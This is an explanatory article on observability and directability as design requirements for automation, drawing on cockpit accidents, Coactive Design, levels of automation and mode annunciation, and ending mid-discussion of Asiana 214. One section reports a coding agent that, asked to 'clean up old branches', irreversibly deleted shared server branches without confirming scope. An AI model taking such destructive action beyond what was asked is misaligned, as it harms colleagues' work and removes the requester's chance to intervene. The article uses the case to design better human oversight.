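# Observability and directability as design requirements for automated agents

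## What observability and directability mean

Observability and directability are two requirements that researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, place on automated agents. These agents include autopilots, robots, driving systems and programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer. An agent is observable when the available feedback lets the people around it understand its state, activity, intentions and limits. It is directable when those people can change what it does, in time and in enough detail to be useful, without taking over the whole job. Much of the vocabulary comes from research on airline cockpits, where crews have long supervised automation that flies most of the route.

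### An autopilot that compensated until it could not

On 19 February 1985 China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 with 274 people aboard, was cruising towards Los Angeles at 41,000 feet when its outer right engine lost power. A dead engine on one side makes an aircraft yaw and roll towards that side. The autopilot countered the roll by turning the control wheel to the left, and turned it further as the plane slowed, until it reached its limit. The plane rolled over and fell 31,500 feet before the captain recovered it. The plane was badly damaged, and two people suffered serious injuries.

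The cognitive scientist Donald Norman used this accident as the opening case of *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989; published in a journal in 1990), which makes an argument about automation in general. He argued that the autopilot had worked properly, but that almost nothing about its work had reached the crew in a form they would notice. This left them out of the control loop (the cycle of comparing a system's actual state with the desired one and correcting the difference). A common complaint was that modern machines automate too much, which takes people out of the loop and makes them notice trouble late. Norman agreed that the crew was out of the loop, but not that too much automation was the reason.

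Donald Norman asked readers to picture a captain who hands the plane to the autopilot, and then one who hands it to the first officer, who flies by hand. To the captain, both arrangements are automation. But a first officer who had to hold the wheel further and further to one side would very probably mention it, and the captain would start looking for a cause. Something similar happened during a fuel leak that a crew reported in 1987. The flight engineer mentioned a puzzling gauge reading, the captain then noticed that the wheel was turned to the right, and when the first officer disconnected the autopilot, the plane began to roll. It was about 2,000 pounds out of balance, and the autopilot had been correcting for the uneven weight all along.

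Norman also described an accident that involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter plane crashed on Cape Cod after the captain, possibly already dead from a heart attack, failed to answer the first officer's callouts. The captain rarely answered callouts, so his silence did not alert the first officer. The case supports Norman's claim that missing feedback is the problem whether a person or an autopilot is flying. It also weakens the contrast between autopilot and first officer, since a human partner can give just as little feedback. Norman was still planning a formal experiment on that contrast when he wrote.

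He argues that feedback is missing because automation can work without it. A designer asked to build a device that holds a plane level has finished once the device does so. Only the people who must step in when it fails need to know how hard it is working.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates air accidents, had reached a different conclusion. Its *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) gives the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the malfunction and his failure to monitor his instruments, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The report also qualifies Norman's account, in which the crew was unaware of the developing problem. The flight engineer had told the captain that the engine had failed, and the captain was trying to stop the resulting loss of airspeed.

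The captain did not know how far the wheel had turned. The autopilot could not use the rudder and could turn the wheel only about 22 degrees. When the captain switched it off, the wheel was at 22.9 degrees. For most of the preceding three minutes and forty seconds, the heading had barely changed and the attitude indicator had shown the wings nearly level. Only the airspeed and the wheel showed that the autopilot was losing control, and the wheel was outside the captain's regular scan.

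In the last half-minute the plane rolled past 45 degrees. The attitude indicator, right beside the airspeed indicator, showed the roll, but the captain did not see it. This weakens the case that better feedback would have been enough, because this feedback was good and went unread. A remark about the wheel, though, could have come minutes earlier, when there was still time to use it. The NTSB also concluded that the autopilot "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. The NTSB and Norman differ more over the remedy. The investigators thought the captain should have disconnected the autopilot and flown by hand, as his training recommended, while Norman wanted autopilots that report their own effort. In a later essay on automated cars, Norman gave his old paper a different emphasis, saying that automation is most dangerous when it is nearly complete, because its supervisors become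 complacent. A better display helps only if the supervisor looks at it, and a complacent supervisor is less likely to look.

### The two requirements

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, turned this kind of complaint into design requirements. They argue that many systems of people and machines perform adequately only because resourceful people cope with uncommunicative machines, and that investigators who trace a failure to "human error" tend to miss this. Designers can make an automated agent a "team player", they write, by building in observability and directability from the beginning. Observability means that users can see what the agent is doing and what it will do next, relative to the state of the process. Directability means that users can redirect the agent's activities fluently when they see a need to intervene.

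The qualification "relative to the state of the process" excludes many displays. A light that reads "heading hold" describes the autopilot, but it informs the crew about the flight only when they can also see that holding the heading now takes nearly all of the autopilot's control authority.

The requirement that people be able to redirect an agent "fluently" is just as demanding. The 747's captain could direct its autopilot up to a point. He used its pitch control to begin a descent, decided that the speed was still falling, and disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster. That gave him full command of a plane already far into a roll he had not noticed. Human factors researchers call this a bumpy transfer of control, and it is why an off switch, though necessary, satisfies directability poorly. The episode also shows that observability and directability depend on each other, since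 a person who cannot see what an agent is counteracting cannot judge what will happen when it stops. The reverse case, in which someone must answer for an outcome without enough power or information to control it, is called the authority-responsibility double bind.

Woods and his collaborators say feedback should be event-based, future-oriented and pattern-based. Event-based feedback highlights changes as well as current values. Future-oriented feedback helps people anticipate what is coming and where to look next. Pattern-based feedback lets people spot an abnormal condition at a glance, without reading and comparing separate numbers. In Norman's fuel leak example, the gauge for the leaking tank was accurate, but a crew member had to notice that the level was falling while a different tank was feeding the engines. An event-based display would mark when the leaking tank's level began to drop.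 A future-oriented one would show when the imbalance would exceed what the autopilot could correct. A pattern-based one would show the two wings side by side, making the uneven load obvious.

### Available data and the other senses of "observability"

The information was technically available in all of Norman's cases. The autopilot flew by moving the pilots' controls, so anyone in the cockpit could have seen from the wheel how much it was compensating. Norman took part in an informal re-enactment of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator. The second officer had read the accident report beforehand and still did not notice the wheel. One informal run is weak evidence, but it fits the accident records.

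Klein, Woods, Bradshaw, Hoffman and Feltovich (2004) describe an army exercise in which a critical event appeared on the brigade's shared display. The commander could not tell whether a particular staff member had noticed it, and called that person to check. Data is available if a person could read it somewhere, but observability depends on whether that person, with their workload, will draw the right conclusion from it in time. Adding data can make things worse. Norman gave the example of a cockpit in which every instrument has its own single-threshold alarm, and warned that a talkative machine could become a nagging back-seat driver.

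"Observability" has two other technical meanings, and both are closer to data availability. The term comes from control theory, the mathematics of regulating systems that change over time (IBM, *What is business observability?*). A linear system has a hidden state x that evolves as x′ = Ax + Bu, where u is the input, and an outside observer sees x only through the output y = Cx. The system is observable if a record of u and y over some finite period determines the starting value of x. For a state with n components, this holds exactly when the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, CA², …, CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n.

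The state of a cart on a straight track is its position and velocity. With a position sensor, the stacked matrix has rank 2 and the cart is observable, because its velocity can be worked out from successive positions. With only a velocity sensor, the rank is 1, because velocity readings can't show where the cart started. Control theory has a matching property, controllability, which a system has if some input can drive its state to any chosen value.

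Observability in control theory assumes an observer with a perfect model and unlimited time to calculate. By that standard, the autopilot on China Airlines Flight 006 was observable, because the wheel angle alone was enough to work out how close it was to its limit. The human-factors requirement applies to an observer who is tired, busy with a failed engine and looking at something else. Directability differs from controllability in the same way, because a suitable input may exist that nobody in the cockpit can find and apply in time.

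Software engineers adopted the word "observability" for diagnosing faults. IBM's *What is observability engineering?* defines it as the ability to understand a complex system's internal condition from its external outputs, specifically its telemetry. Telemetry usually means logs (time-stamped records of events), metrics (numbers such as processor load or response time) and traces (the path of one request through the many services that handle it). Engineers can search, filter and return to these records as they look for the source of a fault, but someone supervising an agent during a task needs to know immediately whether to step in. An agent built on a language model can log every command it runs, and so count as observable to the engineers who maintain it, while the person who assigned the task cannot tell that it has misunderstood the assignment.

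### How predictability became a third requirement

Klein and his co-authors treat the two requirements as part of a wider account of teamwork. They argue that people who act together need a tacit agreement to cooperate, common ground (the knowledge and assumptions they share and keep repairing), and the ability to predict and direct one another. They use this account to derive ten challenges in making automation behave as a team player.

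Observability falls mainly under two of the challenges, though none of them is called that. Agents must make the relevant parts of their status and intentions obvious to their teammates, and they must help manage attention by pointing people to important changes without overwhelming them. The example given for attention closely resembles Norman's, with an autopilot that compensates invisibly for ice on a wing until it nears its limit. The usual remedy is to set fixed alarm thresholds, but Klein and his co-authors think this works poorly because in practice the alarms trip too early or too late.

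The article devotes one of its challenges to directability, which it defines among human teammates as the capacity to deliberately assess and modify one another's actions as conditions and priorities change. For software, it recommends policies, which are rules that people can change while the system runs, without rewriting its code or relying on the cooperation of the component they want to restrain. Another challenge, goal negotiation, is also relevant to redirection, since an agent that cannot represent or revise its goals has no good way to accept new ones.

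Predictability is how well people can anticipate an agent's next actions, so that they can plan their own. In 2002, Christoffersen and Woods included this in observability, as seeing what the agent "will do next". The 2004 article treats it separately, with good reason. People working closely together plan around what their partners will do, so a wrong guess can disrupt their work even when they can see every step as it happens. And no display can make up for an agent's capricious behavior. A system can also have one property without the other: a washing machine with an opaque door is predictable but barely observable, while a program that shows each step of an erratic search is observable but unpredictable. The article adds that an agent that adapts to its user may become harder to predict, which makes the user hesitate to adapt in return.

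These arguments draw on human teamwork and past accidents, and the article reports no experiment to test them. Later authors still took up observability, predictability and directability as a set, and *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023) includes "OPD" in its list of abbreviations. Design methods have also developed to address the same concerns, notably interdependence analysis, which derives display and control requirements from how each party depends on the other in each subtask.

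Norman thought the trouble with automation came from its intermediate intelligence, which was powerful enough to take over but too limited to handle every abnormality. He allowed that a machine that never failed would need no human and therefore no feedback. Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, hold that short of that point, the need for observability and directability grows with capability. They note that more advanced airliners typically require longer training than their predecessors did. They treat directability as coordination and negotiation, which let a team adapt to circumstances once work has begun. The two positions are compatible if the intermediate range is wide, and Johnson and Vera expect people to remain a vital part of all but the simplest systems for the foreseeable future.

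### Modes and automation surprises

Klein and his co-authors recall the well-known finding that flight management systems, the computers that fly most of an airliner's programmed route, often leave pilots asking what the automation is doing, why it is doing that, and what it will do next. The reason for its behavior is frequently its mode, a setting that determines which rules the automation follows, so the same input can have different effects in different modes.

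On Flight 006, for example, a fuel-saving computer held the plane's altitude and speed during cruise. When the captain turned one selector to "off", the autopilot stopped holding altitude and instead held the angle of the nose, which he could now change with a small control wheel on the console. The autopilot still controlled the wings as before, following the navigation system's track. The captain said he made the change on purpose. A pilot who had forgotten it, or had turned the selector by accident, would have expected the plane to stay at 41,000 feet.

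An automation surprise occurs when automation does something its users did not expect or cannot explain. The term is closely associated with the cockpit research of Nadine Sarter and David Woods. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, a final report to NASA, Woods and Sarter (1998) begin by acknowledging that new flight-deck technology had brought both economic and safety benefits. A surprise can happen without a malfunction, because the automation may be following its rules exactly while the crew has different rules in mind or the world no longer matches the conditions the rules assume. It can also happen without a mode change. The 747's autopilot, for example, stayed in the same roll mode throughout and reached the limit of the control it could apply.

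Such events still occur in newer aircraft. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) presents a re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. They found that changes in the automation's configuration can be hidden from crews or poorly communicated to them, and that one automated system can obscure another's misbehaviour. Automation can also counteract or overrule a crew's attempts to recover, which is a failure of directability. Woods expects software agents to misbehave too as people delegate more authority to them. Because Rayo and colleagues chose cases in which something had already gone wrong, their analysis shows how these failures unfold but not how often they occur.

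## Work out what people need to see and change

The designer of an observable and directable agent has to decide which of its states to display, to whom and when, and which of its actions people should be able to change. Interdependence analysis is a procedure for making those decisions. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) developed it in *Coactive Design* for teams of people and robots, after finding that existing models of teamwork listed traits such as clear roles and good communication but gave engineers little guidance on what to build. The goal is just enough observability, predictability and directability for the job.

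### Required and optional dependence

Johnson and colleagues use "capacity" for everything an agent needs to do a job competently by itself, including knowledge, skills and resources such as time. A robot sent to fetch a soda may know where the refrigerator is and how to open it but lack the battery charge for the trip. An agent that lacks part of the capacity is dependent, and interdependence is the set of relationships through which the parties manage such dependencies.

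Some of these relationships are required. For example, a robot that can lift 50 pounds needs help to move a heavier object. Other relationships are optional but can make the work faster or more reliable, as when one person warns another that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues think that how teams handle optional relationships often separates great teams from good ones, but they report no measurements of this.

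Meeting one dependence can create another. A blind person who relies on a guide dog to get around also needs a way to control where the dog goes. Automation can also create new dependences, so designers have to repeat the analysis whenever they change the system.

### From subtasks to requirements

The analyst builds a table whose first columns break the job into subtasks. The next column lists the capacities each subtask requires, such as sensing an object, making a decision about it or moving it. The remaining columns set out alternative ways to divide the work, each with a different team member performing the subtask and the others supporting that member. A robot can support a person as well as the reverse.

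The analyst then colors each cell. A color has one meaning for the performer and another for a supporter:

| Color | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the subtask | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with perfect reliability | Could make the work more reliable |
| Orange | Has some capacity, but not enough | Can supply capacity that the work requires |
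| Red | Has no capacity | Cannot help |

An orange performer beside an orange supporter marks a required dependence, and yellow beside yellow marks an optional one, in which help would make the result more reliable. When two members can both do the work, the team can choose who does it. If every supporter is red, the performer has to work alone, so the designer should focus on making that performer dependable.

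The designer decides which of these relationships to support, and each choice leads to specific requirements. Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a robot from Fong's 2001 thesis. The robot could avoid obstacles but could not always tell whether one was passable. A remote person could help it judge but first had to see the obstacle, which is an observability requirement. The person's answer had to change what the robot did next, which is a directability requirement. The robot also had to ask for help, predictably, before driving on. Fong met all three requirements with a handheld screen that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself.

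Other mechanisms could have met the same requirements, and Johnson and colleagues say that choosing among them will probably remain more of an art than a science. After adding a mechanism, the designer checks whether it has disturbed any other relationship in the table.

### Picking up a hose

Johnson and colleagues used the method in the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, a software competition run by DARPA, the US defense research agency. Each team remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot called Atlas, which had to cross rough ground, attach a hose to a spigot and drive a vehicle. DARPA delayed every signal by at least half a second and limited bandwidth to encourage autonomous solutions. The team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), to which several of the method's developers belonged, accepted the bandwidth penalty and designed its system for an operator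 and a robot working together.

The team's published example is the subtask of picking up the hose. Nobody can balance a walking robot through a half-second delay, so the robot had to handle its own footsteps, and the team put a large share of its effort into a reliable walking algorithm. The operator could easily recognize the hose, so the team never wrote software for that. Both the robot and the operator could position the hand for the grasp, but neither was completely reliable, and the team supported both. Only the operator could verify the grasp.

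These ratings shaped the interface. Because the hand hid the hose from the robot's camera, the team built a three-dimensional model of the scene that the operator could view from any angle. The operator placed a virtual hose in this model to tell the robot where the real one was. When the robot's estimate of its position drifted, the operator could see that the virtual hose no longer lined up with the camera image and drag it back into place. A virtual arm showed each proposed reach before the robot moved, in green if the arm could achieve it and in red if it could not.

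The analysis also explained why a scripted grasp failed repeatedly. The team had recorded a successful grasp for the robot to replay, which removed the operator's chance to verify the grasp, and the robot could not verify it itself. The team then added observability and predictability by letting the operator step through the script and preview each action. An operator who saw a bad hand position could still only abort and write a new script, so the final version added directability by letting the operator change, repeat or skip a step.

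### How much credit the method deserves

IHMC won the virtual competition with 52 of 60 possible points, ahead of Worcester Polytechnic Institute with 39 and MIT with 34. The usage records give some idea of why. In its five hose runs, IHMC used an average of ten scripts per run, and half of the scripts needed the operator to intervene. Eight of the 50 scripts failed, and the team recovered each time. The operator sent 99% of arm commands through the virtual arm but could also control individual joints, and the team says it would have failed three of the five runs without that option.

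These figures are stronger evidence for the design than for the method. No comparison team built an interface for the same robot software without an interdependence table, and the heavy investment in walking may account for part of the margin, although Worcester's robot and IHMC's each fell 12 times. Johnson and colleagues concede that a creative designer could have devised the same mechanisms unaided. They claim their approach makes the process repeatable, but one team's success cannot establish that.

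Later rounds used physical robots. Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues (2017) report in *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* that the team finished first or second in all three phases, which is unlikely to be luck. The South Korean team KAIST won the 2015 final, using custom software built for low bandwidth. According to The Robot Report, third-placed Carnegie Mellon worked in much the same way as IHMC, and its team leader credited "the robots and the humans working together". These results are good evidence for designing around joint work, but weaker evidence for this particular way of analyzing it.

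### An invented example: cleaning up old branches

The same steps apply to software agents. Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from an internal incident log, in which a user asked the company's coding agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of changes in a code repository, and they can exist only on one person's computer or on a server that colleagues share. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match against them and issued a delete command. Anthropic says its automatic check would now block this, because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only local branches.

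The table below is an invented analysis of that request, and its ratings are assumptions. It covers one alternative, in which the agent does the work with support from the person who made the request and the people who wrote the branches.

| Subtask | Capacity needed | Agent | Requester | Authors | What the design must provide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List branches | Access to the computer and the server | Green | Red | Red | Nothing for this row alone |
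| Judge which are old | Telling abandoned work from paused work | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Date, author and merge status of each branch; a way to take any branch off the list |
| Delete local branches | Knowing whether the work exists elsewhere | Yellow | Yellow | Red | A warning about work with no other copy; deletion only from the agreed list |
| Delete shared branches | Knowing whether the request covers them and whether colleagues need them | Orange | Orange | Orange | A separate question about shared branches; a way to consult authors; no deletion without an answer |

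The agent can list the branches without help, but it must still show the list on screen. The requester cannot help judge which branches are old without seeing them, just as Fong's operator could not judge an unseen obstacle. The list should also show merge status (whether the main version already contains a branch's changes), because a branch can look old and still hold the only copy of someone's work.

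In the incident, the agent went straight from a pattern to a deletion, so no one else had a chance to contribute. A designer could easily miss this by listing the wrong capacity. If the last row covered only whether the agent could issue the delete command, it would be green and look safe. But the agent didn't know what the user wanted or who else relied on the branches. Anthropic describes a related honest mistake, in which an agent wrongly assumes a branch is its own.

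The authors' column shows a limit of asking the requester for approval. The requester can say whether the request covers shared branches but may not know that a colleague plans to return to one of them next week. The row also needs a different rule about silence. Fong's robot could reasonably drive on when nobody answered, but an agent about to delete a colleague's work should do nothing if nobody answers.

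A full analysis would also consider the requester as the performer, with the agent preparing the list and the requester deleting the branches. That takes more of the requester's time, but the design no longer needs a way to stop the agent halfway through a deletion. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how many branches there are and how much of the requester's attention the job deserves.

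### What a level of automation leaves open

An older way to describe the division of work is to place a system on a scale of levels of automation. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed the best-known scale in 1978, with ten levels ranging from a human who does everything to a computer that acts without consulting anyone. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. In later schemes, the system can change its level while it runs, which is often called adjustable or sliding autonomy.

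Johnson and colleagues criticize the approach behind these schemes, which is to divide a job into tasks and allocate each one to a person or a machine. The right allocation can change from one moment to the next. They argue that letting the system adjust its level does not solve the problem, because the designer must still work out what to adjust and when, and can seldom predict how a change will affect everything else. They also borrow a point from the organization theorists March and Simon, that taking an assignment of tasks literally makes problems of coordination disappear. In the hose task, the important question was how two unreliable parties could position one hand together, and allocating the subtask to either one would not have answered it.

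A single level of the 1978 scale can include very different designs. Near the middle of the scale, the computer carries out an action if the human approves. In the branch example, a prompt that reads "Delete 14 branches?" fits that level, and so does one that lists every branch with its author and marks the shared ones. Only the second lets the requester contribute what the agent lacks, as shown in the table.

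Sheridan concedes part of this in his reply. Canellas and Haga (2020) quote him as saying in 2018 that the levels were never meant to be "a prescription for designing automation". He also criticized the US road-safety regulator's categories for automated vehicles as inappropriate to their context. On this view, the levels are meant to describe systems, and critics have faulted them for failing to guide design, which was not their purpose.

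Other defenders do want the levels to inform design. The engineer David Kaber questioned their usefulness in the article that opened a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. In reply, Wickens (2017) argued in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others could meet some of Kaber's concerns. Wickens's model treats the degree of automation as a trade-off. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley keeps the level as one design choice among several. She also describes an "automation conundrum", in which overseers become less likely to notice critical information and to be able to take over as a system's automation increases and becomes more reliable.

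A generalization like Endsley's is useful before anyone has designed a screen, and an interdependence table does not provide one. The dispute is partly about whether such predictions are accurate enough to use. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt it, citing a 1985 criticism that methods for allocating functions assumed large amounts of human performance data, calibrated to each new design. Designers can use both tools, taking the level of automation as a rough early warning and using the table to specify the interface. But the table has its own data problem, because someone has to decide what color each cell should be.

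### Labor, judgment and changing abilities

The work grows quickly with the size of the team. In a team of n members, each can be the performer with the other n − 1 in support, so a complete table needs n² ratings for every capacity. The branch table contains 12 ratings, but it would need 36 if the agent, the requester and the authors were each treated in turn as the performer. Johnson and colleagues report that the method saved effort overall in a nine-month project because it showed them which software not to write, but they do not report how long the analysis took.

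The ratings are also a matter of judgment. Yellow covers everything from a robot that fails once in a thousand attempts to one that fails every third time, and Johnson and colleagues report no test of whether two analysts would color the same table alike. *Authoring and Operating Humanoid Behaviors On the Fly using Coactive Design Principles* (2023), which analyzes a humanoid robot opening a door, changes the color code to a single scale from green for "sufficient" to red for "not functional", and draws arrows between the parts that depend on each other. This version is good for finding weak components, but its colors no longer have separate meanings for supporters.

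An alternative is to compute interdependence from a log of what a team did. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) counts two actions by different agents as interdependent when the facts that the first makes true are all among the conditions that the second requires, written add(a) ⊆ pre(b). The interdependence is constructive if it helps to reach the goal and does not merely repeat a loop. Two analysts with the same log would get the same count. But because the measure needs a log, it can't guide a first design. It also leaves out warnings that cause someone not to act, a kind of optional help that the table can capture.

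A supporter's color also shows only the potential to help. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) cites a finding that combinations of people and AI performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, with benefits more likely where people could rely on the AI appropriately. A requester who approves a list of branches without reading it adds a step without making the work more reliable. A yellow cell therefore marks a possible benefit that needs to be checked in user testing.

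Agents whose abilities keep changing cause the most trouble, because each rating holds for only one stage of a system's development. Johnson and colleagues could rate their operator as able to see the hose only after they had built a basic video display, and they say the table must evolve with the design. A language-model agent can change without its designer doing anything, for instance when a supplier replaces the underlying model, and it may handle one repository well and another badly. The joint-by-joint arm control suggests keeping a second way of doing the work even when the first is rated as sufficient. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a review, faults related research for relying on fixed task boundaries. It also reports that Nagy and Miller have proposed using interdependence analysis to decide where people should intervene in machine-learning systems whose code is hard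 to inspect.

The clearest recent applications of Coactive Design are still in robotics. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) credits it as the direct motivation for the interfaces that expert operators use to write and supervise a humanoid's behaviors. Work on AI agents has mostly adopted the ideas rather than applied them, and *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) describes putting them into practice as a complex challenge. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) starts from the same three requirements and examines how they can be met when several people and agents work on something at different times. In the branch example, an agent might return a month later to a list of "old" branches the requester approved, when some of them are in use again.

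## Show what the automation is doing now

Designers can use an interdependence table to establish that a person needs to know an agent's current state, but they still have to find a way to show it. Cockpit designers have worked on this problem for decades, and their standard solution is the flight mode annunciator, a row of short labels showing which autopilot, flight director and autothrottle modes are active or armed. The flight director gives steering cues that the pilot can follow by hand, shown on the pilot's main display. The autothrottle, which some manufacturers and regulators call autothrust, sets engine power.

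### Reading the annunciator

On a Boeing 777, the annunciator runs along the top of the primary flight display, the screen where each pilot reads attitude, airspeed and altitude. *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot's Monitoring Performance* (Li, Horn and colleagues, 2020) describes three columns and a status field. The left column shows the autothrottle's mode. The middle column shows the roll mode, which steers the plane left or right, and the right column shows the pitch mode, which points the nose up or down. The status field shows whether the autopilot is flying or the flight director is only displaying cues.

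During a normal instrument landing, the labels are SPD, LOC, G/S and A/P. These mean that the autothrottle is holding the speed while the autopilot follows one radio beam lined up with the runway (the localizer) and another that marks the descent path (the glideslope). Other manufacturers arrange the fields differently. Garmin's *AFCS Status Box* (2026) shows a small-aircraft display with autopilot status on the far left, lateral modes in the center and vertical modes on the right.

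An active mode is controlling the plane or guiding the pilot now, while an armed mode becomes active only if a certain condition is met. For example, a crew can arm the localizer mode while flying a fixed heading, and the system will switch to it when the plane reaches the beam. Both the 777 and the Garmin display show active modes in green and armed modes in white. Garmin's *Flight Director Modes* (2026) explains that when an armed mode becomes active, its label moves to the active field and appears in inverse green and black for ten seconds. The 777 also highlights a new mode for ten seconds.

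The mode labels are short, but there are many, and their meanings depend on one another. AeroSafety World (2008), the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, quotes Boeing researchers who counted about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes on a typical airliner. They found that some pilots wrongly believed every vertical navigation mode takes its target altitude from the programmed flight plan.

Even finding out what is controlling the airspeed can take a pilot several steps. Either the autothrottle controls it with engine power, or the pitch mode controls it by raising and lowering the nose. If the left column reads SPD, the autothrottle is controlling speed. If it reads HOLD or THR, the autothrottle is engaged but not controlling speed, so the pilot has to look in the pitch column for a mode that is, such as FLCH SPD or VNAV SPD. The pilot must then check the status field, because a pitch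 mode moves the nose only when the autopilot is flying.

### Changes the crew did not command

A pilot who presses a button to select a heading expects the label to change and knows when to look. Many mode changes happen without a button press to prompt that look. An armed mode, for example, engages when its condition is met, possibly minutes after the pilot requested it.

In a reversion, the system switches from the selected mode to another, usually a more basic one. For example, if Garmin's flight director loses the GPS signal it is following, it reverts to holding the current bank angle, and a flashing amber label marks the loss. The flashing stops when the pilot responds or after ten seconds. A pilot who was busy during those ten seconds has to work out from the remaining labels that the system is no longer following the route.

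A mode can also change as a side effect of an action the pilot took for another reason. The altitude selector on Flight 006 could have surprised a crew in this way.

Because the pilot has no reason to look for reversions and side effects, the system needs to make them more noticeable than changes the pilot has just commanded.

### What the rules require

Paragraph (i) of eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, part of the US federal standards for airliners, requires manufacturers to indicate the current mode, any armed modes, transitions and reversions. They must also group the controls and indications logically and make the indications visible to both pilots in all expected lighting. "Selector switch position is not an acceptable means of indication," according to the rule. A switch shows only which mode someone selected. The system may have rejected that selection, may not have acted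 on it yet, or may have left the mode since.

The paragraph dates from a 2006 revision, which the US Department of Transportation says applies to new designs and significant product changes. Older aircraft types can therefore fly with annunciators that nobody has assessed against the paragraph.

*Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes one acceptable way to comply with the agency's rules. Mode labels should be in the pilot's forward field of view, for example on the primary flight display. They should show explicitly, and as simply as possible, what the system is doing and what it will do, along with targets such as the selected speed or altitude. Active modes should differ from armed ones in both position and color.

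The FAA asks for clear annunciation of every change that matters to the crew, especially reversions. Altitude capture, the short phase in which the plane levels off, is one such change because the pilot's inputs may have different effects during it. When an armed mode engages, the FAA wants an extra cue, such as a box or flashing, for a brief period, such as ten seconds. A failure to engage or arm should also be apparent, as should a conflict between two of the crew's commands, such as asking for a climb and then selecting an altitude below the plane.

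The FAA also acknowledges that experience in service has shown that mode labels alone may not be clear or compelling enough, especially when crews are busy. It advises designers to consider what would happen if the crew missed a mode change and to add an alert where necessary. If the autopilot stays engaged but drops out of its approach mode, the FAA calls for an aural warning, a visual alert or both. It otherwise limits sounds for mode changes to special cases.

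A mode label also can't show how hard the automation is working, which was Norman's complaint about Flight 006. An autopilot may, for example, hold a sustained roll command because of uneven thrust, icing or a fuel imbalance. Under the heading "bark before bite", the circular advises designers to consider an alert for this, early enough for the crew to take over before the autopilot disengages.

European rules are very close to the American ones. EASA's *CS 25.1321 Arrangement and visibility*, a page of standards from the European regulator that also contains CS 25.1329, gives paragraph (i) in almost identical words. EASA had proposed the revised text as corresponding to the US rule. The differences are small:

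- European guidance names invalid sensor data as a particular reason why a mode may fail to arm or engage.
- The FAA wants pilots to see a "difference or conflict" between their commands, while the European text mentions only a difference.
- In paragraph (f), the US rule wants the function of controls such as the vertical speed selector plainly marked where necessary to prevent confusion. The European rule also accepts a function that is "readily apparent".

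### Air Inter 148: the same digits in two modes

On 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter was approaching Strasbourg at night on instruments. It carried 96 people, according to the BEA, the French accident investigation agency. The FAA's *Airbus A320-111* recounts that the crew had planned to use runway 23 but accepted runway 05 when the plane was very close to the start of the approach. The plane then began a very steep descent and hit a mountain near Mont Sainte-Odile, killing 87 people.

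The crew set the descent on a panel with two modes. Its window showed a 3.3-degree descent as 3.3 in flight path angle mode, and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as 33 in vertical speed mode. A pilot who meant to set an angle while the panel was in vertical speed mode would have seen the expected digits without the decimal point.

At a ground speed of 145 knots, the two settings produce very different descents. The plane covers about 14,700 feet per minute, so on a 3.3-degree slope it descends at 14,700 × tan 3.3°, or about 850 feet per minute. Descending at 3,300 feet per minute is nearly four times as fast and makes a slope of about 12.7 degrees.

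The heights fit this explanation. *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, by RVS, a research group at Bielefeld University, puts the start of the descent at 5,000 feet, 11 nautical miles from a radio beacon. The plane hit the mountain 9 miles from the beacon, at 2,620 feet. Two miles take about 50 seconds at 145 knots. In that time, a 3.3-degree descent would have taken the plane down 700 feet to 4,300 feet, the height RVS says it should have been at. A descent of 3,300 feet per minute would have taken it down about 2,700 feet. It actually lost 2,380 feet, which is reasonable if the descent took a few seconds to build up.

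The arithmetic shows which descent the plane made, but RVS notes that investigators did not definitively establish why it was descending so fast. According to the accident database Aviation Safety Network, the investigating commission did not rule out a fault in the control panel, but held that the design of the vertical mode controls could have contributed.

A mode label on another display offers little protection here, because a pilot turning a selector is looking at the selector. Showing the units beside the number would help more, since "3,300 ft/min" does not look like "3.3°". The FAA's circular reports a related problem in which crews selected wrong values because one control set several kinds of target.

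### Asiana 214: an autothrottle that was not controlling speed

On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 flying as Asiana Airlines Flight 214 struck the sea wall short of the runway at San Francisco after a visual approach in clear weather. Three passengers died. The NTSB found that the crew had lost automatic speed control without knowing it.

The plane was too high, and the pilot flying wanted to descend faster. He selected FLCH SPD, a mode that climbs or descends to whatever altitude is set on the panel. The crew had already set 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, and the plane was below that, so the automation began a climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. Moving the levers switched the autothrottle to HOLD, a mode in which it leaves the levers where they are and does not control airspeed. Neither the two pilots at the controls nor a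 third observing from behind them noticed the new mode label.

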